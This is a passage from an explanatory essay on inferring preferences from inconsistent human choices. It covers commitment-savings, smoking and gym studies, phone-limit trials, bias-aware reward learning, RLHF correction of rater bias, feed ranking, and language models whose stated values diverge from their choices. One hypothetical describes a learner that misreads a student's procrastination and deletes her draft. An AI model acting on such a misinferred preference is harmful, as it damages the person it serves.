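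False beliefs about the tasks probably explain little of this, because participants did ten of each kind before every decision and knew how dull they were. They may have misjudged how busy they would be, or their tastes may have changed, as Rothbard would say. The choices they made in week 4 count somewhat against both explanations. Participants could choose whether their plan or their later revision was more likely to count, and 59 per cent favoured the plan when the choice was free. Those who favoured the plan had earlier cut an average of 3.6 tasks from a day's work when that day arrived, compared with 0.9 for the others. It looks as though some people knew they would put work off and wanted to prevent it.

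However, when favouring the plan meant giving up 25 cents, 91 per cent of participants preferred to keep their options open. Augenblick and colleagues warn that their procedure may not have been suited to measuring such small differences in price. The stakes were also tiny, since the average revision moved about two minutes of work.

A more recent experiment, Reddinger (2025), suggests that the Berkeley study's design may understate present bias. In that study's first block, each revised division had only a 9 per cent chance of counting. Reddinger asked workers to divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, both two days ahead and when the work was imminent. The bias was far greater when the consequence of a decision was certain as well as immediate. This is a single job-market paper, but the woman's choice at midnight also has a certain and immediate consequence, because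 the feed appears as soon as she unlocks it.

### Paying to have fewer options

Suppose that a person has one ranking of her options, that it stays the same all day, and that she always takes the best option available. A set of options is then worth as much to her as the best thing in it. If B is everything she could do tonight and A is what remains after she blocks the feed, then

max U over A ≤ max U over B

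A person who expects to choose according to her current ranking has no reason to pay for a website blocker. If it blocks an option she wouldn't have chosen, she gains nothing, and if it blocks one she would have chosen, she is worse off by her own ranking. Someone who does pay must therefore expect to choose something she now ranks lower.

Random error doesn't explain this in the woman's case. A person who follows the Boltzmann choice model might pay to remove a bad option that she sometimes picks by accident, but the woman picks the feed on most nights, and under that model a choice made most of the time can't be an accident.

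Such a payment is good evidence against a single constant ranking, and against the view that each lapse expresses one. It is weaker evidence of weakness of will. The woman may bind herself because she ranks sleep higher now and foresees that her tastes will change by midnight. To rule that out, an observer would have to know what she judges best while she is scrolling.

### Savings that people lock away

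In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested whether people outside the laboratory would choose to restrict their own access to savings. They arranged for a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 clients a savings account from which, except in emergencies, they could not withdraw money until they reached a date or a balance they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, and 202 clients, or 28 per cent, opened it.

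After a year, the clients who had received the offer, including those who turned it down, had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos more than a control group. That was only about $8, but roughly 80 per cent of their initial savings. The estimate is imprecise. It is also unclear how much the restriction itself contributed, because the bank's staff visited these clients at home and stressed the importance of saving. A third group received a visit without the offer, and the difference between the two visited groups' average increases could have been due to chance. However, clients who received the offer were about 6 percentage points more likely than the third group to have increased their savings at all. About half of those who opened the account made no deposits after the first.

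Before the bank made its offer, a survey asked clients to choose between hypothetical sums at different dates. Women who were impatient about the present but patient about the future were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, as one would expect if they were protecting their savings from their later impatience. Among men, the difference was 5 points and could easily have been due to chance.

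The women may instead have been protecting their savings from other people. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) point out in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* that a locked account can keep money away from a spouse, or give its owner an excuse not to help relatives and neighbours. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when the bank offered them an account of their own. Ashraf and colleagues doubt that husbands are the main explanation, because single women were at least as likely as married ones to open the account, and wives in the region usually manage the household's money. But they acknowledge that single women often live with relatives who may make demands too.

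If a wife locks her savings away from her husband, her own ranking may never change. The account takes an option away from him, so the argument about shrinking sets of options doesn't apply to her. An observer who took every locked account as a sign of weak will would misread her.

### Smokers who bet on themselves

Giné and colleagues worked with the same bank to test a contract aimed more clearly at a person's own temptations. The bank's staff approached smokers in the street and offered 781 of them a way to stake money on quitting. A smoker who signed deposited at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and could add more over the next six months. If a urine test then found no nicotine, the bank returned the money without interest. Otherwise it gave the money to charity.

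Eighty-three smokers, or 11 per cent of those offered the contract, signed it. By the end, their average stake was about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income. About two-thirds of them failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. A year after the offer, the bank asked everyone it could find to take a surprise test with no stake attached. Smokers who had received the offer were 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom 9 to 15 per cent had stopped smoking. The ranges depend on assumptions about people whom the bank couldn't find or who refused the test.

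The contract also brought social pressure. Most of the smokers offered it could have a bank employee visit every week to collect their deposits. Twelve per cent of those offered the visits signed, compared with 4 per cent of those who would have to go to a branch. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* says that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money at stake and how much from contact with the collectors. Like the gun in Caplan's test, the collector's visits add a motive, and some smokers may have quit to avoid embarrassment.

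Some of the 89 per cent who declined the contract were probably content to smoke, although 72 per cent of the smokers offered it had said that they wanted to stop at some point in their lives, and 18 per cent that they wanted to stop now. Others may have thought they could quit without help, or expected to fail and didn't want to lose money as well. Someone who is sure she will fail has good reason to refuse the contract, even if she smokes against her better judgement. Low take-up therefore doesn't show that few people have trouble with self-control, but the direct evidence of people binding themselves comes from a minority, who may not resemble the rest.

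Overconfidence makes even that evidence harder to interpret. Of the smokers who signed, 74 per cent had said that they would quit within six months, but only about a third passed the test. A smoker who is certain of passing expects to get her deposit back, so she expects to pay almost nothing for the restriction. She presumably signed because she thought the contract would help, but the size of her deposit doesn't measure how much she would give up to be free of cigarettes.

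Giné and colleagues suggest that some of those who failed may still have gained, by smoking less for a time or by making a later attempt more likely to succeed. They also disclose that Karlan was president of a company offering commitment contracts and that Zinman advised it.

### Gym members and their forecasts

People can misjudge their future behaviour even when they haven't signed a commitment contract to resist temptation. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for up to about four years, using billing records and the cards members handed in at the door. Members who chose a monthly contract costing over $70 came 4.3 times a month on average and paid more than $17 a visit. They would have saved about $600 over their membership by buying ten-visit passes for $100 each.

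Someone who looked only at the payments might conclude that these members enjoy wasting money. Their forecasts provide a better explanation. Users predicted 9.5 visits a month and made 4.2. At a typical fee of about $79,

79 / 9.5 ≈ $8 a visit, and 79 / 4.2 ≈ $19 a visit

so the contract was a bargain if the forecast was right. The choice of contract looks like a false belief, though the belief concerned the members' own conduct rather than exercise.

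Members might also choose a flat fee as a deliberate commitment device, since making each visit free could encourage them to go. This would explain why they pay more than they need to, but not why they overestimate how often they will come, or why some let more than two full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation for the whole pattern is overconfidence, whether people overrate their self-control or their efficiency at getting things done. They concede that pressure from the clubs' salespeople could also explain most of it.

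The false forecast explains why people joined, but not why they stayed at home. The door records would be the same whether a member decided each evening that the gym wasn't worth the trip or thought that she should go and watched television anyway.

DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that if they had seen only the gym contracts and assumed that members forecast accurately, they would have concluded that members exercised at least twice a week. A machine with access to someone's bank statements could make the same mistake and infer that she is keener on exercise than her attendance suggests. Her attendance record alone, however, would not show that she had wanted to be someone who goes to the gym.

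### How much phone use comes from weak self-control

A large trial has studied people in the woman's situation. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults to install an app that recorded their phone use. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They let some randomly chosen participants set daily time limits for each app. A change to a limit took effect only the next day, so a person who reached it at midnight usually could not undo it on the spot.

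Of the participants who could set limits, 78 per cent chose limits that restricted them and kept using them to the end. Their use of the listed apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Participants would also give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits. This is much more than the Berkeley students would pay, and it is hard to explain if each person had one constant ranking.

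Carrera and colleagues warn that people may accept a commitment device to please the experimenter or because they choose carelessly. Allcott and colleagues think this is less of a worry in their trial of screen time limits, since participants kept limits going for weeks rather than accepting an unfamiliar contract once. Participants who valued the limits more also tended to report more trouble with their phones. But the surveys led participants through setting limits that matched the screen time they called ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the limits would have had less effect without this help.

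A separate part of the trial offered randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day during those weeks. Compared with participants who weren't offered the payment, they still used the apps 19 minutes less a day in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less for a while seems to make people want them less, so some of what looks like a taste for scrolling may result from earlier scrolling.

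Participants predicted this quite accurately but hardly acted on it. Those who knew a payment was coming had a reason to cut down early, because a weaker habit would make the paid weeks easier. They cut down only 12 per cent as much as the economists' model predicts for someone who takes the habit fully into account, and possibly not at all. Aristotle's description of people who have knowledge without using it fits them rather well. False belief fits less well, although participants without either treatment did use the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had forecast.

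Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate is larger than the 22 minutes that the limits saved because, in their model, each lapse strengthens the habit and increases later use. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. The sample was also self-selected, and the trial ran early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people were using their phones more. A brief from the Hamilton Project (2026), a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, puts the share at about one-third, but it draws on the same 2020 trial.

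### When answers change and nobody is tempted

People also contradict themselves when they have nothing to gain. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025, published at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many dependent children they had, how many years of life they stood to gain and how much they drank. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in changing layouts that made them hard to recognise.

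The main results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. They did so more often when the considerations conflicted than when almost everything favoured one patient.

The Boltzmann choice model predicts some of this. With β = 1, someone who departs from her usual answer 6 per cent of the time values the two patients ln(0.94/0.06) ≈ 2.8 units apart. If she departs from it 20 per cent of the time, the gap is about 1.4. On this model, a pair is harder when she values the two patients more equally. But Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and found that agreement between the models fell modestly as the time between sessions grew. Random error around fixed preferences would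 not make a person's answers a worse guide to her later ones as time passes.

Weakness of will is an unlikely explanation, because choosing the other patient brings no immediate reward. Changed judgement and inattention are more plausible, but it is often impossible to tell which occurred from the answers alone. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Their later answers are better evidence of their values if they had worked out what mattered to them, but the earlier ones are better if they had grown tired and taken shortcuts. Another group kept changing how much weight they gave different features. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one.

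The participants were not doctors and no patient's life depended on their choices, so they may have taken less care than people who make such decisions for real. Two weeks is also a short time for moral views to change. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't reveal why someone changed her mind, and that developers will have to ask people for their reasons. They leave open whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or a combination of the two.

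### Which self has the right values

The same question arises in the trials with work, cigarettes and phones. Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance, so their 31 per cent is an estimate of that excess. The error could be in the plan rather than the use, as with the woman's sums in the morning and at night. Augenblick and colleagues' 9 per cent may likewise reflect laziness on the day or excessive zeal the week before.

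People's later verdicts do not settle the matter. In the savings study, 110 accounts reached their chosen date within the year, and clients left the money in all but one. They may still have endorsed the plan once they were free to drop it, but half of all the accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and people often leave small sums alone. Smokers who passed the surprise test had stayed off cigarettes, or quit again, with no money at stake, which is better evidence that they wanted to. For the larger number who signed and failed, the contract may have been the mistake.

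Measures of well-being also do not settle whether a person's plans or their behaviour better reflects what they value. Allcott and colleagues paid participants to use their phones less, and the participants reported that they could concentrate better and avoid distraction. Changes in their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. Even a clear rise in happiness would favour the plan only if the person valued happiness most.

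None of these studies asked people in the middle of a lapse which option they thought better. Asking would help to separate weakness of will from a change of mind, and researchers could easily send the question to the woman's phone at midnight. If she answered that she should be asleep, that would count against a change of mind. But her judgement could still be mistaken, as Huckleberry Finn's was, and the experimenter would need a normative assumption to decide whether it was. Experiments of this kind don't supply one.

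## Tests of systems that learn from imperfect choosers

Researchers who simulate a chooser know its preferences, so they can check whether a learning system has inferred them correctly. Nobody knew what the Philippine smokers or the Berkeley students wanted. In tests on users of real platforms, researchers have to compare clicks with something else, usually what the users say.

### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

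*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes an early simulation in which a character called Alice walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut chain. She takes the shortest route to the cafe, but it passes one of the donut shops, and she eats there.

A learner that assumes Alice plans well, apart from random slips, can't explain this well. If she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. If she wanted donuts, she should have gone to the branch closer to where she started.

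Evans and colleagues allow for hyperbolic discounting. Take a weight of 1/(1 + d) for an outcome d steps away, and suppose, with invented numbers, that donuts bring Alice 10 when she arrives and cost her 8 one step later, while the cafe brings 4 on arrival and 6 one step later. The donut shop on her route is four steps from the start and the cafe is six. Then:

from the start: donuts = 10/5 − 8/6 ≈ 0.7, cafe = 4/7 + 6/8 ≈ 1.3

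from the shop door: donuts = 10 − 8/2 = 6, cafe = 4/3 + 6/4 ≈ 2.8

She sets out for the cafe but eats donuts instead, even though the cafe is worth 10 to her and the donuts 2 without discounting. The nearer branch, three steps from the start, is worth only 0.9 to her when she sets out, so she has no reason to go there.

Alice is naive, like the agent who bought a gym membership and then went home. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. Her detour serves the same purpose as the website blocker.

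The learner starts with a large set of possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which places are open, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own lapses and how often they slip at random. It gives more weight to those who would be more likely to take the observed route. From Alice's walk, it infers that either her choices are very random or she is naive and likes the cafe more than donuts, but not so much more that she could have walked past the donuts.

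In another test, the learner was given three walks by one person, who ate donuts twice and reached the cafe once, by Beth's detour. A learner without discounting infers that the person prefers donuts. The learner that allowed for discounting put the probability that the person preferred the cafe at 59 per cent, and higher if random slips were assumed at the start to be less likely. Of 50 people who judged the same walks, 54 per cent chose the cafe, with a margin of 7 points either way, so opinion may have been evenly split. Even clear agreement would show only that the learner reaches the same conclusion as people do, and that conclusion could be wrong.

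The judges also needed background to infer temptation. The 120 people who had already seen evidence that Alice preferred the cafe rated temptation as the best explanation of her route. Other people explained a man's similar walk without seeing such evidence or knowing whether he knew the area. They were more likely to suggest that he didn't know about the nearer branch or liked the second one better.

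### Learning the flaw from data

Evans and colleagues had to list the possible flaws in advance, and a wrong guess about the flaw can be harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she misjudged how long the work would take. A learner that attributes her behaviour to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy it again.

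Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could find the chooser's flaw for itself. They added assumptions because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this is impossible without them. One version of the learner was given 7,000 examples along with what the chooser wanted in each. It trained a neural network to imitate how the chooser planned, then used that network to infer what the chooser wanted in 1,000 new cases. Another version was never given what the chooser wanted. It began with a network trained to plan perfectly and adjusted it to fit the chooser's behaviour. Both versions assumed that the chooser has the same flaw in every task.

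The choosers moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. To score a learner, Shah and colleagues planned the best route for the rewards it had inferred, and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward that route collected. These are some of the percentages:

| Simulated chooser | Learner assumes perfect planning | Learner assumes Boltzmann choice | Learner finds the flaw from known cases |
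|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Naive discounter, like Alice | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 |
| Naive discounter who also slips at random | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 |
| Boltzmann chooser | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Overconfident chooser who also slips at random | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| Average of all twelve choosers | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 |

Learning the flaw was better on average, though not for every chooser. The version that was never given the chooser's rewards averaged about 86 per cent. When Shah and colleagues removed its initial assumption that the chooser was roughly competent, its average fell to about 3 per cent, and a variant that alternated between training the planner and the rewards scored below zero. The theorem predicts this kind of failure.

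When the chooser planned perfectly, an exact calculation of perfect planning scored 98.1 per cent, about 11 points more than the learned neural network. It also beat the network for the naive discounter, scoring 96.1 per cent, even though its assumption of perfect planning was slightly wrong for that chooser. Later networks may have narrowed the gap. However, the exact calculation scored only 8.7 per cent for the Boltzmann chooser.

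The grid also made the task easier than real life, because a chooser who eventually reaches the best square shows the learner where it is, and the learner needs little else to score well. The woman with the blocker ends most evenings on the feed, so a learner that assumes people end up at what they value most will wrongly infer that she values the feed most.

### When a flaw makes behaviour more informative

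Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. They simulated choosers with a range of biases, including impatience, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and told the learner which bias each chooser had. In small random environments, all but one of the biases they tried could, at the right strength, make the chooser's preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

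Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares much about speed, so an observer can't tell from her driving how much she cares. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake by going off the road if she cares a lot about speed, and merges if she cares less. The learner had to infer which of four possible sets of preferences the driver had. After watching a driver who looked seven steps ahead, it was in effect still guessing among the four. After watching one who looked three steps ahead, it did about as well as if it had given the true set a probability of one half.

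The same thing can happen with the blocker. Suppose a learner knows that an evening of scrolling is worth 10 to the woman and that she halves whatever comes later. She blocks the site in the morning, when the scrolling and the tiredness are both still to come, so the harm from tiredness must be more than 10. She unlocks it at night, so half the harm must be less than 10, and the full harm less than 20. A woman without present bias would go to bed whether the harm was 11 or 500, so her behaviour would show only that it was more than 10. The inconsistent woman's behaviour reveals more, but only to a learner that already knows about the halving.

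When Chan and colleagues had a learner wrongly treat biased choosers as Boltzmann choosers, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted chooser walks to a small reward because it can't see a larger one further off, and the learner concludes that the far reward can't be much better than the near one.

The learner's theory of how people err doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. A learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better. This is encouraging for anyone who believes people are impatient but doesn't know how impatient. It doesn't help settle whether the woman is wrong at night or in the morning, because those are different kinds of error.

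All of these choosers were simulated. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes later work by several groups. Much of it keeps the Boltzmann model but lets β, which measures how closely choice follows utility, differ between demonstrations and comparisons, between experts and novices, and between easy and hard questions. A learner can then trust some choices less than others, but it still treats every error as noise. Biechy and colleagues' simulations, in which an observer provokes a user into revealing her bias, belong to a separate line of work on detecting bias.

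### Training on biased comparisons

Horter and colleagues vary β from one judgement to the next in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A well-known question that misleads human raters describes Linda, a former student activist. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model that learns from such raters will also favour the wrong answer.

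In their method, a language model acts as a judge. It reads the question and the answer the rater chose, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a judgement starts to lose its weight, and k is how sharply it does so. In the main test k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A judgement with D = 0.3 gets a β of about 0.95 and counts almost fully, while one with D = 0.5 gets about 0.05 and hardly counts.

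The main test used a collection of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. For each question, Horter and colleagues paired a sound answer with a biased one, and made up the raters' marks so that three out of four favoured the biased answer. They then trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on the result. Before this training it chose the sound answer 42.4 per cent of the time. These are the percentages afterwards:

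| Biased marks for each sound one | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted for each judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

The figure of 1.8 per cent shows how training can magnify an error. If raters favour the biased answer by three to one and β is fixed at 1, that answer's reward is about ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher. Training then pushes the language model towards whichever answer scores higher, so the model almost always makes a mistake that raters make three times in four. Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did no better.

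On a smaller collection of 205 questions, the adjusted method scored 49.2 per cent and the alternatives about 9 or 10. It beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but this could be chance because only 21 questions were left for testing. Accuracy on this collection stayed at about 9 per cent when β depended only on whether the question was tricky, which showed that the judge must take the answer into account. A method that discounts every mark on tricky questions loses the unusually useful marks from raters who avoid the trap, as in the Linda problem.

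The success depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Compared with fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but by a point at most for the four on which it did little better than guess. The method also required someone to know what a sound answer was. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge, reversing its verdict where it was consistently backwards, and chose k and θ by how well these values separated sound answers from biased ones.

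That is easy in the Linda problem, because probability theory settles it, but much harder for the woman at midnight. A judge told that preferring the present is a bias would mark down her scrolling, while one told that people underrate their evenings would mark down her blocker. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown people to be less rational. Their raters were also simulated, and made the mistakes that the question sets were built to contain. Real raters working on ordinary questions may make different ones.

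### A user with two systems

Feeds learn from users who are not trying to judge what they see. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model such a user as two decision-makers: a deliberate System 2, which decides whether to start using the feed, and an impulsive System 1, which decides when to stop. The names come from a distinction in psychology.

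If System 1 stops with probability α after each item, the expected number of items is 1/α. If α is 0.05 for short videos and 0.5 for long articles, the woman will watch about 20 videos at a sitting and read about 2 articles. A platform that uses time spent as a measure of value will conclude that she values the videos ten times as much. On this model, the ratio shows only how hard it is for her to stop watching or reading, and she might rate the two articles higher.

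She could try to teach the platform otherwise by refusing the videos. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out what this would require of her. In the model, the algorithm chooses between a tempting item a, which holds every user for longer, and an item b. Some users get more out of b and others more out of a, and the algorithm has to infer which type each user is. Its payoff rises with the time users spend, so it starts with a if enough users prefer a.

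Let r(a) and r(b) be what each item is worth to a user who gets more out of b, and let γ be the weight she gives to the next recommendation relative to the present one. If she accepts a every time, she gets r(a) at each step. If she refuses it once, she gets nothing now, but the algorithm learns what sort of user she is and offers b from then on. Refusing pays if

γ × r(b) > r(a)

Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead she takes into account. It has to be longer than

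r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If the articles are worth 10 to a user and the videos 2, a horizon of 1.25 steps is enough for her to refuse the videos. She needs a horizon of 5 steps if the videos are worth 8, and 10 if they are worth 9. With a shorter horizon, she accepts the video every time, so the algorithm keeps offering it and she loses a little at every step for as long as she stays. The algorithm is hardest to correct when the videos are worth almost as much as the articles, because each time she refuses a video, she gives up almost as much as she stands to gain from the next item.

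A small button that says "not interested" would help, even if pressing it is a nuisance. It lets her tell the algorithm what she wants without refusing every video in order to do so. Suppose that the videos are worth 8 and hold her twice as long as the articles, and that pressing the button costs her 1. The horizon she needs falls from 5 to

(10 − (8 × ½ − 1)) / (10 − 8) = 3.5

Shirali proved these results for a simplified model and did not test them on users. In the model, the user knows exactly what each item is worth to her, her deliberate side can commit to a strategy, and the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves. All three assumptions make it easier for her to steer the feed than it would be in practice. Even with these assumptions, a user who values each step half as much as the one before has a horizon of only 2, so she could steer the feed only if articles were worth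 more than twice as much to her as videos.

The model also allows a person to want different things at different times. In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working, although she loves a singer whose songs distract her. In the evening she wants the singer. The same listening record can therefore misrepresent what she wants during the day but reflect it accurately in the evening.

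### Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) audited Twitter by comparing the timelines its engagement ranking produced with chronological ones. Across the first ten posts of each timeline, Elon Musk, who owned the company, appeared 1,236 more times under engagement ranking. The next largest gain was 144, for the political commentator Ron Filipkowski. Reuters appeared 518 fewer times, the *New York Times* 394 fewer, CNN 246 fewer and Fox News 198 fewer. The accounts that gained included partisans of both the American left and right.

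These counts measure what the ranking changed, but not what users would have preferred. News agencies post all day, so they fill any timeline that puts the newest posts first, and almost any other ordering would push their posts down. Finding out whether the ranking served users requires asking them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the audit as showing that ranking for engagement can amplify divisive content while making users less satisfied.

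People's answers are a different kind of evidence from their clicks, and they have their own faults. A user may say she wants more posts like one she has just read because it flatters her side. A feed that followed such answers could become less angry but also show her fewer posts from people who disagree with her. She may also describe the reader she would like to be, as gym members did when they forecast their visits. And if she is asked only which of two posts she wants, her answer can't show that she would rather not be on the site at all, which is what the woman's blocker suggests.

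Lerman offers an explanation of why engagement and satisfaction differ. Quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn people's quick reactions better than their considered ones. This explanation is an argument, not an experimental finding, but it fits the phone-use trial in which people kept the limits they had set on their own apps.

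Clicks can also mislead when nobody is tempted. Lerman describes an experiment called MusicLab, which asked people to rate songs by unknown artists and ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but which ones varied between groups choosing from the same songs. A control group's ratings of a song's quality did little to predict its success. Downloads partly reflected a song's position on the list, so a learner that treated them as a record of taste would have mistaken the effects of the ranking for preferences.

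### Language models as choosers

Researchers have begun to ask whether language models, too, choose in line with the values they state. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They got a stated ranking by asking each model which of two values mattered more, and a revealed ranking from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted. They measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

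Agreement depended heavily on which answers the models could give. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both parts, agreement was about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, agreement rose to about 0.7, because Mahajan and colleagues kept only the comparisons on which it took a side. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they took a side so rarely that few comparisons were left for the ranking.

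This suggests caution in interpreting people's answers too. A rater who would have said "it depends" but has to choose between two answers leaves the same record as one with a firm opinion. Part of any measured gap between what people say and what they do may therefore come from the questionnaire. On the abstract questions, models gave neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time, but these rates can't be used to estimate how often people are undecided, because developers may have trained the models to avoid taking sides.

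Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, address the problem that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. They gave language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, medical cases from four areas. In one conversation they asked for the probability that the patient had a disease, and in another they asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. Together, the answers let them work out how bad each kind of mistake would have to be for the model's decisions to make sense given its stated probabilities.

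Leaving deferral aside, suppose that missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm. Diagnosing the disease then has the lower expected cost whenever its probability is above

1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

If a model diagnoses the disease at a probability of 0.3 and rules it out at 0.1, its choices fit that ratio. Without the probabilities, the same decisions would also fit a very different ratio if the model's beliefs were different. Yamin and colleagues estimate the ratio with the Boltzmann formula. They assume that a model acts on the probability it reports, which may not be true. They found that asking for the probability in other ways made no significant difference.

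The models' decisions were fairly consistent with their reported probabilities and a fixed set of costs. But all of the models had trouble describing the costs that their decisions implied, and adopting other costs when a prompt specified them. Mahajan and colleagues similarly found that putting a model's own stated ranking into its instructions didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking, and often made them match less well.

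The models' descriptions did not match their decisions, even though no reward was close at hand and no time passed in which their preferences could change. Such a mismatch can therefore arise without weakness of will. Finding one in a person is not enough to show that she gave in to temptation, because she may never have had an accurate idea of how she weighs one thing against another.

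## Proposals to correct or replace observed choice

Even when designers can't take people's choices or their own accounts of those choices at face value, they still have to build systems that act for those people. Economists and philosophers have proposed correcting choices for error before using them, or asking people for the reasons behind them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to stop treating preference satisfaction as their goal.

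### True preferences and laundered ones

John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true ones in the 1977 essay in which he excluded malicious preferences. Her manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted the essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, a collection about utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much good overall as they can.

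An observer who follows Harsanyi still starts from choices and adds what he knows about the chooser's beliefs and state of mind. This works well for Sam, who ate wasabi thinking it was avocado cream. Whether it helps with the woman and her website blocker depends on what goes wrong at midnight. If she underestimates how tired she will be, knowing the facts would correct her choice. If she knows how tired she will be and still gives tomorrow half its weight, the observer has to decide whether that is careless reasoning. Harsanyi's definition doesn't settle this, so the observer needs a normative assumption.

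Economists sometimes look at what better-informed people choose, because nobody can observe what the woman would choose if she were fully informed. Špecián (2019), in *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences*, objects that knowledge can change what an experience is like. A wine expert ranks wines differently from a beginner partly because the wines taste different to her, so giving the beginner the expert's favourite would not satisfy a preference he already had.

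Harsanyi's exclusion of malice addresses a different problem, since a well-informed and careful person can still be cruel. In *Laundering preferences* (2010, first printed in 1986), Goodin points out that someone who counts only utility can't distinguish feeding a starving man from indulging his sadism. Laundering preferences means removing the objectionable ones before adding up the rest. This answers the objection about harmful preferences but doesn't address weakness of will, and someone has to decide which preferences are objectionable.

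Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses several kinds of preference that might be excluded, including moral and political preferences, altruistic and antisocial ones, and personal preferences that rest on preferences about other people. A man who walks to a distant café because he dislikes the immigrants who run the nearer one has a preference of the last kind. A machine with his location data could infer that he likes the distant café's coffee. The machine could avoid some of these problems by ignoring all preferences about other people, but then it would also ignore a mother's wish for her child to do well.

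### Counting only some choices

The economist Richard Thaler tells a story about bringing out a bowl of cashews before dinner. He and his guests eat half of it in five minutes. He then hides the bowl in the kitchen, and everyone is happy. They are glad to have fewer options, like people who pay for a commitment device. Špecián notes that an economist who equates welfare with revealed preference can't explain this.

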